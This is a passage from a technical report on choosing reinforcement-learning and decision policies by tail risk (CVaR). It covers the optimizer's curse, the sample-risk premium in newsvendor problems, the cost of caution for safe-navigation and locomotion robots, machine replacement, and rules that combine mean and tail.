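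*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it can occur even when the estimates are unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in two steps. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the truly best candidate's estimate, and the winner's true value is at most the best candidate's true value. The winner's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best candidate's estimate exceeds its own. With unbiased estimates, the best candidate's excess averages zero, so the winner's averages zero or more.

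If candidates are equally good and their estimates have independent, bell-shaped errors, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard errors with three candidates and 1.54 with ten. It shrinks when the candidates differ in quality, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. For three candidates spaced one standard error apart, Smith and Winkler corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 in 2007. Shared errors also reduce the disappointment, so it helps to test all candidates on the same situations.

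Disappointment grows with the standard error, so it is usually worse for tail estimates. In the example, the winner's clean record overstates its mean by 5.1 and its CVaR at 5 percent by 102, or 20 times as much. *Importance Sampling for Minimization of Tail Risks* (2023) gives a similar factor, about 1/α, for the extra data needed to optimize CVaR instead of the mean.

*Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall* (Caccioli, Kondor and Papp, 2015) examines an extreme form of the problem, using another name for CVaR. If one asset happens to beat another in every period of the record, an investor minimizing the sample CVaR should buy an unlimited amount of the first and bet an unlimited amount against the second. The portfolio then appears to have no risk, but the pattern may reverse in the next sample. The paper found that even with normally distributed returns, an accurate choice needs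 unrealistically long records. A finite candidate set limits the error, but a candidate's perfect record can still make it look safer than it is.

When all 20 candidates are equally risky, optimistic estimates don't make the choice worse, but believing them can do harm, for instance if the developer leaves out a safeguard. If some candidates have been tested more than others, optimism can also lead to a worse choice. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with prior knowledge. Suppose experience with similar policies counts as much as a test of 100 runs with one failure. Adding that to the winner's clean 100 runs gives a failure rate of one in 200 and a CVaR of −41. A rival with one failure in 1,000 runs has a worse raw record, but its adjusted failure rate is two in 1,100, so the developer should prefer it. Ben-Haim points out that it is difficult to know where to get the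 prior. In this example every candidate actually fails 1 percent of the time, so even −41 is too optimistic.

A developer without a prior can correct the bound for the number of candidates. For the chatbot prompts, this correction raises the highest failure rate consistent with a clean test from 3 to 5.8 percent. The developer can also test the winner again and report only the new result. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the error without a new test by having language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias in the reported gain, but single estimates were still off by about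 6 points. These results are for average accuracy, and a tail estimate from the same test would usually have more error.

### Two equally risky actions

The other effect remains even if the developer knows every candidate's CVaR exactly. In *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*, Besbes and Rieger (2026) analyse it for single-number decisions, such as how much stock to order. They measure outcomes as losses, so higher is worse.

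Take a tail level of 50 percent and two actions. The variable action loses 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. The certain action always loses 2. The worst half of the variable action's outcomes consists of equal parts 4 and 0, so its CVaR is 2, the same as the certain action's. Now suppose past data lead to each action half the time. The loss is 4 with probability 1/8, 2 with probability 1/2 and 0 with probability 3/8, and the CVaR is

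(1/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 2) / (1/2) = 2.5

If each action is used in 400 deployments, the variable action produces 100 losses of 4 and 300 of zero, and the certain action produces 400 losses of 2. Together, the worst 200 outcomes from each action are 100 fours, 100 zeros and 200 twos, which average 2. The worst 400 of all 800 outcomes are 100 fours and 300 twos, which average 2.5. The extra 0.5 arises because pooling replaces the 100 zeros in the variable action's tail with twos from the certain action.

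The same thing happens in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for losses, which takes the lowest value over all thresholds z.

| Threshold z | Variable action | Certain action | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Each action's own best z | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The variable action needs a threshold of 0 and the certain action a threshold of 2. The pooled losses have only one threshold, and the best compromise gives 2.5.

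The mean has no threshold, so it has no such effect. The two actions have mean losses of 1 and 2, and choosing each half the time gives a mean of 1.5. A probability of failure behaves the same way because it is the mean of a variable that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. A developer who ranks humanoid controllers by failure probability therefore doesn't raise that probability by switching between equally reliable ones.

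### Splitting a shop's regret in two

Besbes and Rieger compare a selection procedure with an oracle, an imaginary decision-maker who knows the true distribution and always takes the action with the lowest CVaR. The procedure's regret is its CVaR minus the oracle's, and it splits into two parts, neither of which can be negative:

regret = (average CVaR of the selected actions − oracle's CVaR) + (CVaR of the whole procedure − average CVaR of the selected actions)

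The first bracket is the expected post-sample regret, which comes from selecting worse actions than the oracle does. The second is the sample-risk premium. In the example above, both actions are optimal, so the first bracket is zero and the premium of 0.5 is the whole regret. Lu, Shanthikumar and Shen (2015) introduced the criterion behind the split, the CVaR over past data and future outcomes together, in a technical note on inventory.

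The premium is a gap between two true values, whereas the optimizer's curse is a gap between an estimate and the truth. With the 20 copies of policy A, the winner's CVaR estimate is far too optimistic, but the premium is zero because all the copies share a threshold of 10.

One of Besbes and Rieger's cases is the newsvendor problem, in which a shop orders stock before it knows demand. In their version, scaled up here, each unit costs 50 cents and sells for $1, unsold units are worthless, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Ordering 50 units maximizes average profit, at $12.50. If the shop instead maximizes average profit in the worst tenth of cases (a tail level of 10 percent), the best order is 5 units. That order earns an average of $1.25 in those cases and $2.38 overall, which is 81 percent less than the maximum average profit.

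A shop that doesn't know the demand distribution can order the quantity that would have given the best CVaR on past data. With 110 past demands, that quantity is the sixth lowest, which is usually between 3 and 8 units.

| Past demands | Expected post-sample regret | Sample-risk premium | Premium's share of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | $0.23 | $0.74 | 76% |
| 430 | $0.06 | $0.46 | 89% |
| 1,630 | $0.01 | $0.26 | 95% |
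| 6,430 | $0.004 | $0.13 | 97% |

After a sample of slow days, the shop may order only 2 units, which can't earn more than $1 however high demand is. Across many such shops, the worst tenth of results therefore includes ordinary days at shops that ordered too little. With 110 past demands, the two parts of the regret total $0.98, out of the $1.25 that the oracle earns in its worst tenth.

Two other examples involved choosing a number close to a random outcome, with a loss equal to half the squared difference between the two and a tail level of 5 percent. The premium made up 74 to 94 percent of regret in these, so the range across all the examples is about 74 to 97 percent. A high share doesn't mean a high risk. In the table, the premium's share rises even as the premium falls, because the cost of worse orders falls faster.

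*Beyond Expected Profit*, a companion paper by Besbes and Rieger (2026), describes a kind of demand for which the premium never disappears, however much data the shop has. With the prices above, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that nobody wants the product and a 95 percent chance that customers want 100 units. Ordering nothing always earns zero. Ordering 100 units loses $50 in 5 percent of cases and earns $50 in the rest, so the worst tenth also averages zero. The shop orders 100 if fewer than 5 percent of past demands were zero, and nothing otherwise. As the record grows, the chance of each order approaches one half. The pooled worst tenth then contains a $50 loss in a quarter of its cases and zero in the others, for an average loss of $12.50, although every order the shop places is optimal.

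To remedy this, Besbes and Rieger average several neighbouring values in the sorted list of past demands instead of using one. The order then settles near a single amount and the regret eventually falls to zero, but learning is still slower than for the mean. Even with the best possible rules, a shop needs about 16 times as much data to halve the worst regret over all bounded demand distributions under CVaR, compared with four times as much under the mean.

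### When bad choices cost more than variable ones

The premium makes up most of the shop's regret because nearly all the shop's orders are close to the best one. The opposite is true for policies A and B. In the 50-rollout test from the start of this report, a developer picks A about 60 percent of the time and B otherwise. In returns, A's CVaR at 5 percent is −92 and B's is 4, so the average CVaR of the chosen policies is −54. The CVaR of the whole procedure is −57. An oracle would always pick B, so the regret is 61, and the premium accounts for only 3 of that, or 5 percent. Almost all the rest comes from deploying A after a clean test, so this developer would gain far more from a longer test than from a more stable choice.

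### Retraining often and deploying once

The premium matters to someone who applies the same procedure many times, such as a retailer setting orders for thousands of products. If the retailer records one loss from each order, the CVaR of the pooled losses includes the premium, but the average of the orders' separate CVaRs does not. The pooled CVaR is the right measure when each bad outcome does its own damage, for example by closing a branch.

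Language-model developers also select repeatedly, in a continual cycle of saving checkpoints, selecting one and updating it. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (Chen and Li, 2026) shows that optimism can help in this cycle. The current model won partly by luck on the selection questions, so a new version compared with it on the same questions has to beat an inflated score. Under the paper's conditions, which include fixing the update recipes before seeing the selection scores, an exact test has at most a 5 percent chance of approving a new version that is no better. A rule that favours the current model should also reduce switching between near-equal policies, and so reduce the premium, although it can keep a model that was only lucky.

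Besbes and Rieger's results on the size of the premium cover only decisions that consist of a single number, so applying the premium to trained neural policies is an inference. The split of regret uses only the losses that each action produces, so it should hold for neural policies too, but the 74 to 97 percent range may not. Retraining does change policies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same small Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, had a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), two of three seeds scored about 76 and the third scored 68.7.

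Chan and colleagues measure variation between training runs separately from the risk of each trained policy, as does *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026). To include the premium, a developer would have to pool the rollouts from all the policies. With 30 training runs and 30 rollouts of each resulting policy, the pooled CVaR at 5 percent would be the average of the worst 45 of the 900 returns. Subtracting it from the average of the 30 policies' separate CVaRs would estimate the premium. The estimate would be rough, because the worst 5 percent of each policy's returns amounts to only one and a half rollouts.

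A developer who deploys one policy once, and asks only how risky that policy is, can ignore the premium. The policy's CVaR depends on its own outcomes, not on those of policies that would have been chosen with different data. The optimizer's curse still applies, because the developer estimates that CVaR from the same test used to choose the policy.

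## What caution costs on average: robots and machine replacement

Choosing by the tail usually lowers the average return, and a developer can put a number on the loss:

price of caution = mean return of the policy with the highest mean − mean return of the policy that the tail criterion picks

For policies A and B, choosing by worst outcome lowers the average by 4.9 − 4 = 0.9 per run. This loss is zero when both criteria pick the same policy, and it can't be negative if the means are the true ones. It also depends on the candidate set, because adding a policy that is both safe and productive can eliminate it.

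A test in which A never fails makes A look safe and overstates how much choosing B lowers the average. After 50 rollouts without a failure, A's sample mean is 10, so choosing B appears to lose 6 per run, almost seven times the true loss. Adding rollouts improves the estimate only slowly. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimated loss still has a standard error of 1.6, which is larger than the true loss.

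### Steadier gaits at the same return

Caution doesn't lower the average return when candidates have the same average but different tails. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, found many such cases among 600 policies for a simulated walking robot. The policies came from three training algorithms, with 20 seeds per algorithm and ten checkpoints per seed. The simulator and the policies were deterministic, and every rollout began from the same position, so repeating a policy's rollout would always give the same return. To get a distribution of returns, they applied one more training update to a policy and recorded the new return. They did this 1,000 times from the same starting policy, each time with a different batch of training data.

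They measured the bad outcomes by

left-tail probability = P(0 ≤ Y < ½ × the most common value of Y)

where Y is the return after the update. If a robot usually scores 4,000 and 80 of the 1,000 updates leave it below 2,000, its left-tail probability is 8 percent. The measure counts large drops but ignores how far below the halfway mark they go.

Policies with nearly the same mean had widely different left-tail probabilities, which reached roughly 10 percent. Rahn and colleagues also compared two policies with similar returns for a one-legged hopping robot. One had a curved gait that was sometimes faster but often failed after an update, while the other hopped upright and stayed stable. In other robots, the failing policies earned reward at the normal rate until a sudden misstep, so the failure could not be predicted from their earlier performance.

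Rahn and colleagues then looked for ways to make a fragile policy steadier. They gradually blended its parameters with those of a steadier checkpoint from the same training run, and lost almost no return along the way. Blends of policies from different runs often barely worked. When there is no steadier checkpoint to blend with, they proposed continuing to train but rejecting harmful updates. Their procedure estimates the CVaR of the post-update returns for the current policy and the proposed one, and discards the update if the CVaR falls by more than a set tolerance. After 40 updates, this had lowered the left-tail probability more than ordinary training from the same policies. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every decision requires many rollouts.

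These results apply most directly to a policy that keeps learning in use, because a frozen policy is never updated again. Rahn and colleagues suggest that steadier policies may also cope better with unexpected disturbances after deployment, which is plausible but a separate claim.

### Navigation robots without a safe candidate

Tetteh and Fleming measure return and cost separately, so a developer can compare the return a policy loses with the safety it gains. Return measures progress on the task, and cost counts broken safety rules in an episode of up to 1,000 steps. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its average cost over the ten highest-cost episodes out of 100 is no more than 25, the limit that standard methods apply to the average over all episodes.

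They first tested five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks, in which a robot has to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. Each row averages one to four training runs.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
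| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Within each task, the algorithm with the highest return also had the lowest tail cost, so choosing by tail cost would have sacrificed no return. On PointGoal1, choosing by mean cost would have picked CPO, the only algorithm whose mean cost was within the budget. CPO's return was 89 percent lower than TRPO-Lagrangian's, and its tail cost was higher, at 139 against 110.

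None of these candidates was tail-safe, so Tetteh and Fleming tried to train one. They tested four kinds of stricter constraint:

- pursuing reward only in states from which a learned model predicts that the robot can stay safe
- telling the policy how much of its cost budget remains, and replacing its reward with a penalty once the budget runs out
- adjusting the penalty on cost according to the worst recent episodes
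- predicting a distribution of future costs for each action and penalizing the upper end of it

All four failed in the same way. As the penalties grew, the return on PointGoal1 fell towards zero while the tail cost stayed above about 130. On PointButton1, the two methods tested had returns near zero at every setting and tail costs of 200 to 420. The idle agent in the vending-machine simulation at least kept its money, but these robots lost nearly all of their return without becoming any safer.

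### Locomotion robots with safe tails

The result was different when the robot only had to run without exceeding a speed limit. On this task, Tetteh and Fleming compared standard algorithms with their own method, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the predicted tail cost of each action and explores optimistically during training.

| Task | OQ-SAC, return | OQ-SAC, tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian, return | SAC-Lagrangian, tail cost |
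|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

On HalfCheetah, a developer who chose whichever of these two methods has the lower tail cost would give up 12 percent of the return to reduce that cost from 597 to zero. On Ant, choosing the lower tail cost would give up 9 percent of the return for almost no benefit, because both methods' tail costs are already far below the budget.

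How much average reward caution gives up on Hopper depends on the other candidates available. OQ-SAC earned 25 percent less than SAC-Lagrangian, but a variant of OQ-SAC that penalizes the average predicted cost instead of the tail earned 1,246, with a tail cost of 0.5. If that variant is a candidate, choosing by the tail no longer reduces average reward. Developers therefore need to measure the tail when choosing a policy, but they don't necessarily need a tail-aware training method to get a safe tail.

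Another simple method is to set the training limit on mean cost below the real budget. With a limit of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian produced a HalfCheetah policy with no tail cost, but it scored 1,693, which is 41 percent less than OQ-SAC, whose tail was equally safe. The result comes from a single seed.

All these estimates of how much caution lowers average performance are rough. Most of the averages come from three seeds, and SAC-Lagrangian's return on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 2,757 across seeds, nearly as large as its mean.

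### How often a safe episode is also productive

Tetteh and Fleming attribute the difference between the two groups of tasks to how often a policy completes an episode that is both safe and high in return. One OQ-SAC policy for HalfCheetah stayed within the budget in all 200 episodes, with a median return of 2,931. One for Walker2d stayed within the budget in 99.5 percent of episodes, and those episodes had a median return of 2,962. On PointGoal2, safe episodes had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had high returns, but they made up only 7 percent of the test.

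Part of this account follows from arithmetic. If at least ten of 100 episodes exceed the budget of 25, then the ten costliest all exceed it, and so does their average. A tail-safe policy must therefore stay within the budget in more than 90 percent of episodes. To also keep a high mean return, it normally has to earn that return in its safe episodes. The account describes a successful policy but doesn't explain why training finds one for some tasks and not for others.

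Keeping most episodes within the budget doesn't make a policy safe either. In a test with two hazards, 94 percent of episodes were within the budget, but the tail cost was 116. The six unsafe episodes must have averaged a cost of at least 177. The robot also did poorly at its task, with a mean return of −0.4.

The kind of rule may explain more. A running robot controls its own speed, so it can stay just below the limit and keep most of its return. A navigating robot meets a new layout in every episode, and the hazards may lie on the way to the goal. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the reason penalties can't separate danger from progress may be that the task requires the robot to visit places with hazards.

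One experiment varied the number of hazards on PointGoal1 and kept everything else fixed. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the tail cost rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. With 16 hazards, return fell to 6.8 and the tail cost reached 397. This fits the idea that safety requires giving up more return in crowded layouts, but the experiment used a single seed, the two-hazard result didn't fit the pattern, and no setting was tail-safe. Every task with a safe tail was a locomotion task, so the experiments can't separate the effect of hazards from other differences between running and navigating.

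### Replacing a machine as late as possible

In the robot tasks, the policy with the better tail avoided large costs. But a tail criterion can also make the average much worse for a tiny improvement in the tail, as in a machine-replacement problem in *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

The machine has six levels of wear. In each period, the operator keeps or replaces it, but must replace it at the sixth level. Keeping it costs an average of 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 at the first five levels respectively, and replacing it costs an average of 15 at any level. Every cost includes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. There are only 32 possible fixed policies, so Wang and colleagues could calculate the exact performance of each.

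| Policy | Mean cost per period | CVaR of cost at 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Replace from the fourth level of wear (lowest mean) | 6.01 | 15.47 |
| Replace only at the sixth level (lowest CVaR) | 8.13 | 15.22 |

Choosing by CVaR raises the mean cost by 35 percent to lower the CVaR by 1.6 percent. It also leads the operator to run the machine until it can't continue, which most people would call the opposite of caution.

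The reason is that replacement is the worst event in this problem, and every policy has to replace the machine sometimes. The published transition probabilities imply that the lowest-mean policy replaces the machine in 24 percent of periods and the lowest-CVaR policy in 14 percent. Both figures are above 10 percent, so the worst tenth of periods consists of replacements under either policy. Without the noise, both CVaRs would be 15. With the noise, the worst tenth contains the costliest 41 percent of replacements under the lowest-mean policy and the costliest 73 percent under the lowest-CVaR policy. The whole gain of 0.25 comes from averaging the noise over a larger share of replacements.

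The best policy also depends on whether cost is measured over one period or many. Wang and colleagues define CVaR over the cost of a single period in steady operation, which suits an operator who can't afford an expensive month. An operator who cares about the total over many periods would choose the lowest-mean policy. Over 100 periods, its total averages 601, compared with 813 for the other policy. By a rough calculation, the worst tenth of its totals average about 680, so it is better on both the mean and the tail.

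The trade-off is better in maintenance when it prevents the worst outcomes. Baranowski and Bauer (2026), in *Regime-Dependent Value of CVaR in Preventive Maintenance Scheduling under RUL Uncertainty*, scheduled work on four simulated machines over six periods. A failure cost much more than early maintenance, and the planner had an uncertain estimate of how long each machine would last. One schedule minimized the mean cost, and the other minimized the mean plus half the CVaR at 10 percent. In the best case, the second schedule lowered CVaR by 13.4 percent and raised the mean by 0.2 cost units.

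That gain required useful information and the freedom to act on it. When the estimates of remaining life were very unreliable, the tail term's effect on CVaR ranged from a 0.4 percent increase to a 0.5 percent decrease, and with three maintenance slots per period the two schedules were identical. With only one slot per period, the planner had little freedom to bring work forward. Baranowski and Bauer chose each schedule using 300 simulated futures and tested it on 2,000 new ones, so the 13.4 percent doesn't come from selecting schedules on the test data.

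*Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, a 2026 paper, describes a similar trade-off in electricity supply, where thermal power plants back up an offshore wind farm. Greater risk aversion led to more generation and fewer shortages, but also higher operating costs.

### Choosing the tail level

The tail level works as a dial between the mean and the worst case. At 100 percent, CVaR equals the mean and caution costs nothing. The two replacement policies have these CVaRs at other levels, calculated from the published model:

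| Tail level | Replace from the fourth level of wear | Replace only at the sixth level |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15.7 | 15.5 |
| 10% | 15.5 | 15.2 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 10.4 | 12.3 |
| 100% (the mean) | 6.0 | 8.1 |

Choosing late replacement worsens the average by 2.1 at every tail level, but the reduction in CVaR varies from 0.2 to 1.0, and at 50 percent early replacement has both the better average and the better CVaR. A developer should therefore compare candidates at several levels before settling on one. As with pass-or-fail results, the tail level also has to exceed the rate of the bad event in at least one candidate, or CVaR will hardly be better for a policy that has the event less often.

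In other problems, the exact tail level hardly matters. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) compares an ordinary planner with a tail-aware one in a simulated game of laser tag. As the tail level fell from 100 percent to 1 percent, the ordinary planner's tail cost rose from 14.6, its mean cost, to 167.1. The tail-aware planner's tail cost stayed near 20 at every level of 50 percent or below. A mean cost can't exceed the corresponding tail cost, so the tail-aware planner's mean was at most about 20, and caution raised the mean cost by at most about 5.

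### A robot dog that tries its policies in turn

The best tail level may also depend on conditions that the developer can't predict. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) trained walking policies for a four-legged robot at five tail levels, from 5 to 75 percent. Each policy maximized its mean return subject to a limit on CVaR. They compared these policies with one trained on the mean alone using PPO, a standard algorithm.

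In simulations with conditions unlike those in training, no level of caution was best in every setting. The 5 percent policy did best in four of the eight settings, including rough ground and random pushes, the 25 percent policy in two, and PPO in the two closest to training. With delayed motor commands or drifting speed measurements, the 5 percent policy had nearly twice PPO's mean return and nearly twice its CVaR. A cautious policy with a lower mean return than PPO under training conditions can therefore have a higher one in use.

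Zeng and Dixit then tested three of the policies on a real robot, running each one 15 times on every surface. The grass was artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath.

| Surface | 5 percent policy | 25 percent policy | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, success rate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Flat, reward per second | 1.05 | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| Ramp, success rate | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Ramp, reward per second | 0.95 | 1.32 | 1.18 |
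| Grass, success rate | 85% | 60% | 55% |
| Grass, reward per second | 1.01 | 1.14 | 1.09 |

On flat ground, the 5 percent policy's reward rate was 22 percent lower than PPO's, while the 25 percent policy's was only 3 percent lower. On the ramp, the 25 percent policy had both the highest success rate and the highest reward. The most cautious policy took short steps and sometimes failed to climb at all. On grass, it stayed upright most often but earned the least reward. With so few trials, two equally reliable policies would show a gap as large as the one between 85 and 55 percent about one time in nine.

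Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm to choose among the three policies during operation. The algorithm tries one option at a time and records the reward. It favours options with a high average reward so far, but adds a bonus for those it has tried less or whose rewards vary more. Within about two minutes, it settled on PPO for flat ground and the 25 percent policy for the ramp.

On grass, the bandit stopped using the 5 percent policy, which had the best success rate, and divided its choices between the other two. It did this because it ranks policies by mean reward, even though the training was cautious. Each trial also lasted only ten control steps, about a fifth of a second, so most trials contained no fall. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their method overlooks the risk of execution and doesn't favour safer policies with lower rewards.

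The trials carry risk because the bandit has to run a policy to learn that it fails. On the ramp, after 1,250 steps, the bandit still had a 54 percent chance of choosing PPO, which completed only 30 percent of its climbs in the separate test. A robot dog can usually get up after a fall, but an operator with a reserve of 200 who tried policy A for 30 runs would have a 26 percent chance of ruin during the trial. Ranking the options by CVaR would address the bandit's bias toward high averages, but it would need many more trials, and the operator would have to avoid ruin in all of them. Learning in operation therefore suits failures that are minor and reversible, while other failures require the developer to choose a policy before deployment.

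### Tie-breaks, floors and weighted sums

A developer can limit how much average performance is lost to caution by deciding in advance how to combine the mean and the tail. One option is to use the tail to break ties among candidates with nearly the best mean. Another is to set a floor on the tail that every candidate must meet, then pick the highest mean, as in the choice of chatbot prompts. A third is to use a weighted sum of the two. The table applies these rules to four of the candidate sets. The floor is a CVaR of at least 0 for A and B, a tail cost of at most 25 for the robots and a CVaR of at most 15.5 for the machine.

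| Rule | A and B | Ant | Machine replacement | PointGoal1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best tail, whatever the mean | B | OQ-SAC | Sixth level | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Best tail within 10 percent of the best mean | A | OQ-SAC | Fourth level | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| Best mean among those that meet the floor | B | SAC-Lagrangian | Fourth level | None |
| Mean combined with half the CVaR | B | SAC-Lagrangian | Fourth level | TRPO-Lagrangian |

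The tie-break keeps the loss in average performance within the chosen margin. This protects the machine's operator from giving up too much average performance for better worst outcomes, but it also selects policy A over B, because B's mean is 18 percent lower. On Ant, the tie-break gives up 253 points of return to improve worst outcomes that were already safe.

A floor avoids both mistakes when the operator knows how much harm is tolerable. But it doesn't limit how much average performance the operator gives up, and it may reject every candidate, as it does on PointGoal1. Rejecting them all is probably right for a robot that could injure someone. The weighted sum always selects a policy, and on PointGoal1 it selects one whose tail cost is more than four times the budget.

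A weighted sum also requires deciding how much the tail counts relative to the mean. Sometimes a wide range of weights leads to the same choice. With a weight of 1 on the mean, B beats A at any weight on CVaR above about 0.01. For the machine, Wang and colleagues gave CVaR a weight of 1 and the mean a weight of only 0.3, which was enough to select the policy with the lowest mean cost.

Some reasonable compromises can't win at any weight on CVaR. Suppose three policies have means of 10, 6.5 and 4, and CVaRs of −100, −50 and 0. The middle policy beats the first only if the weight is above 0.07, and beats the last only if it is below 0.05. Choosing the highest mean among policies with a CVaR of at least −60 would select the middle one.

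Some weighted sums replace CVaR with a measure of spread. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, recommend ranking policies by a lower confidence bound:

score = mean return − weight × spread

Despite its name, this bound describes how much individual runs vary, not how uncertain the estimate of the mean is. Flageat and colleagues measure this spread with the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the returns from their median. They chose it because a few unusual rollouts hardly affect it.

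That makes it a poor measure of rare failures. Policy A returns 10 in 99 percent of runs, so its median is 10 and its median distance from 10 is zero. Its score is therefore 4.9 whatever weight the spread is given, and it always beats B. Flageat and colleagues motivate their method with an example that has the same problem, a robot that cooks a superb breakfast on 85 percent of days and burns the eggs on the rest. If the superb breakfasts all score the same, the robot's spread is zero. The standard deviation, which they also tested, would be higher because of the burnt eggs, but it penalizes unusually good runs as much as bad ones.

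The weight can also let a trivial difference decide the ranking. On a simulated walking task with random starting positions, policies from the algorithm SAC had an average return of 7,269 and a spread of 1.70. Policies from a method that also trains for low spread had an average return of 5,156 and a spread of 0.11. At a weight of 2,000, the second group ranked first. A developer who followed that ranking would give up 29 percent of the average return to reduce typical variation by less than two points.

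Exponential utility is a weighted sum that does respond to rare failures. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, train policies with a version of this score:

score = (1/β) × ln E[exp(βR)] ≈ mean + (β/2) × variance

A negative β represents caution, and the approximation holds when β is close to zero. The exponential gives very bad returns far more weight than moderately bad ones. The suggested rule for choosing β multiplies a preference between −1 and 1 by the size of the mean return and divides by the variance, both measured on a policy trained to maximize the mean return. For policy A, β is 0.0019 times the preference, and the developer switches to B at a preference of about −0.33.

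On the CliffWalking task, the cautious version took 17.0 steps on average and kept farthest from the cliff, while the version trained for the mean took 15.5. Path lengths varied between seeds by about as much as this difference. In a portfolio test on shares from 2021 to 2023, Jonnalagadda and colleagues found that the cautious policy with the best results on earlier data gained 22 percent, while the policy trained for the mean lost 90 percent. The mean-trained policy had learned to borrow heavily, and its strategy didn't carry over to the new period, so the result isn't evidence that caution raises returns in general.
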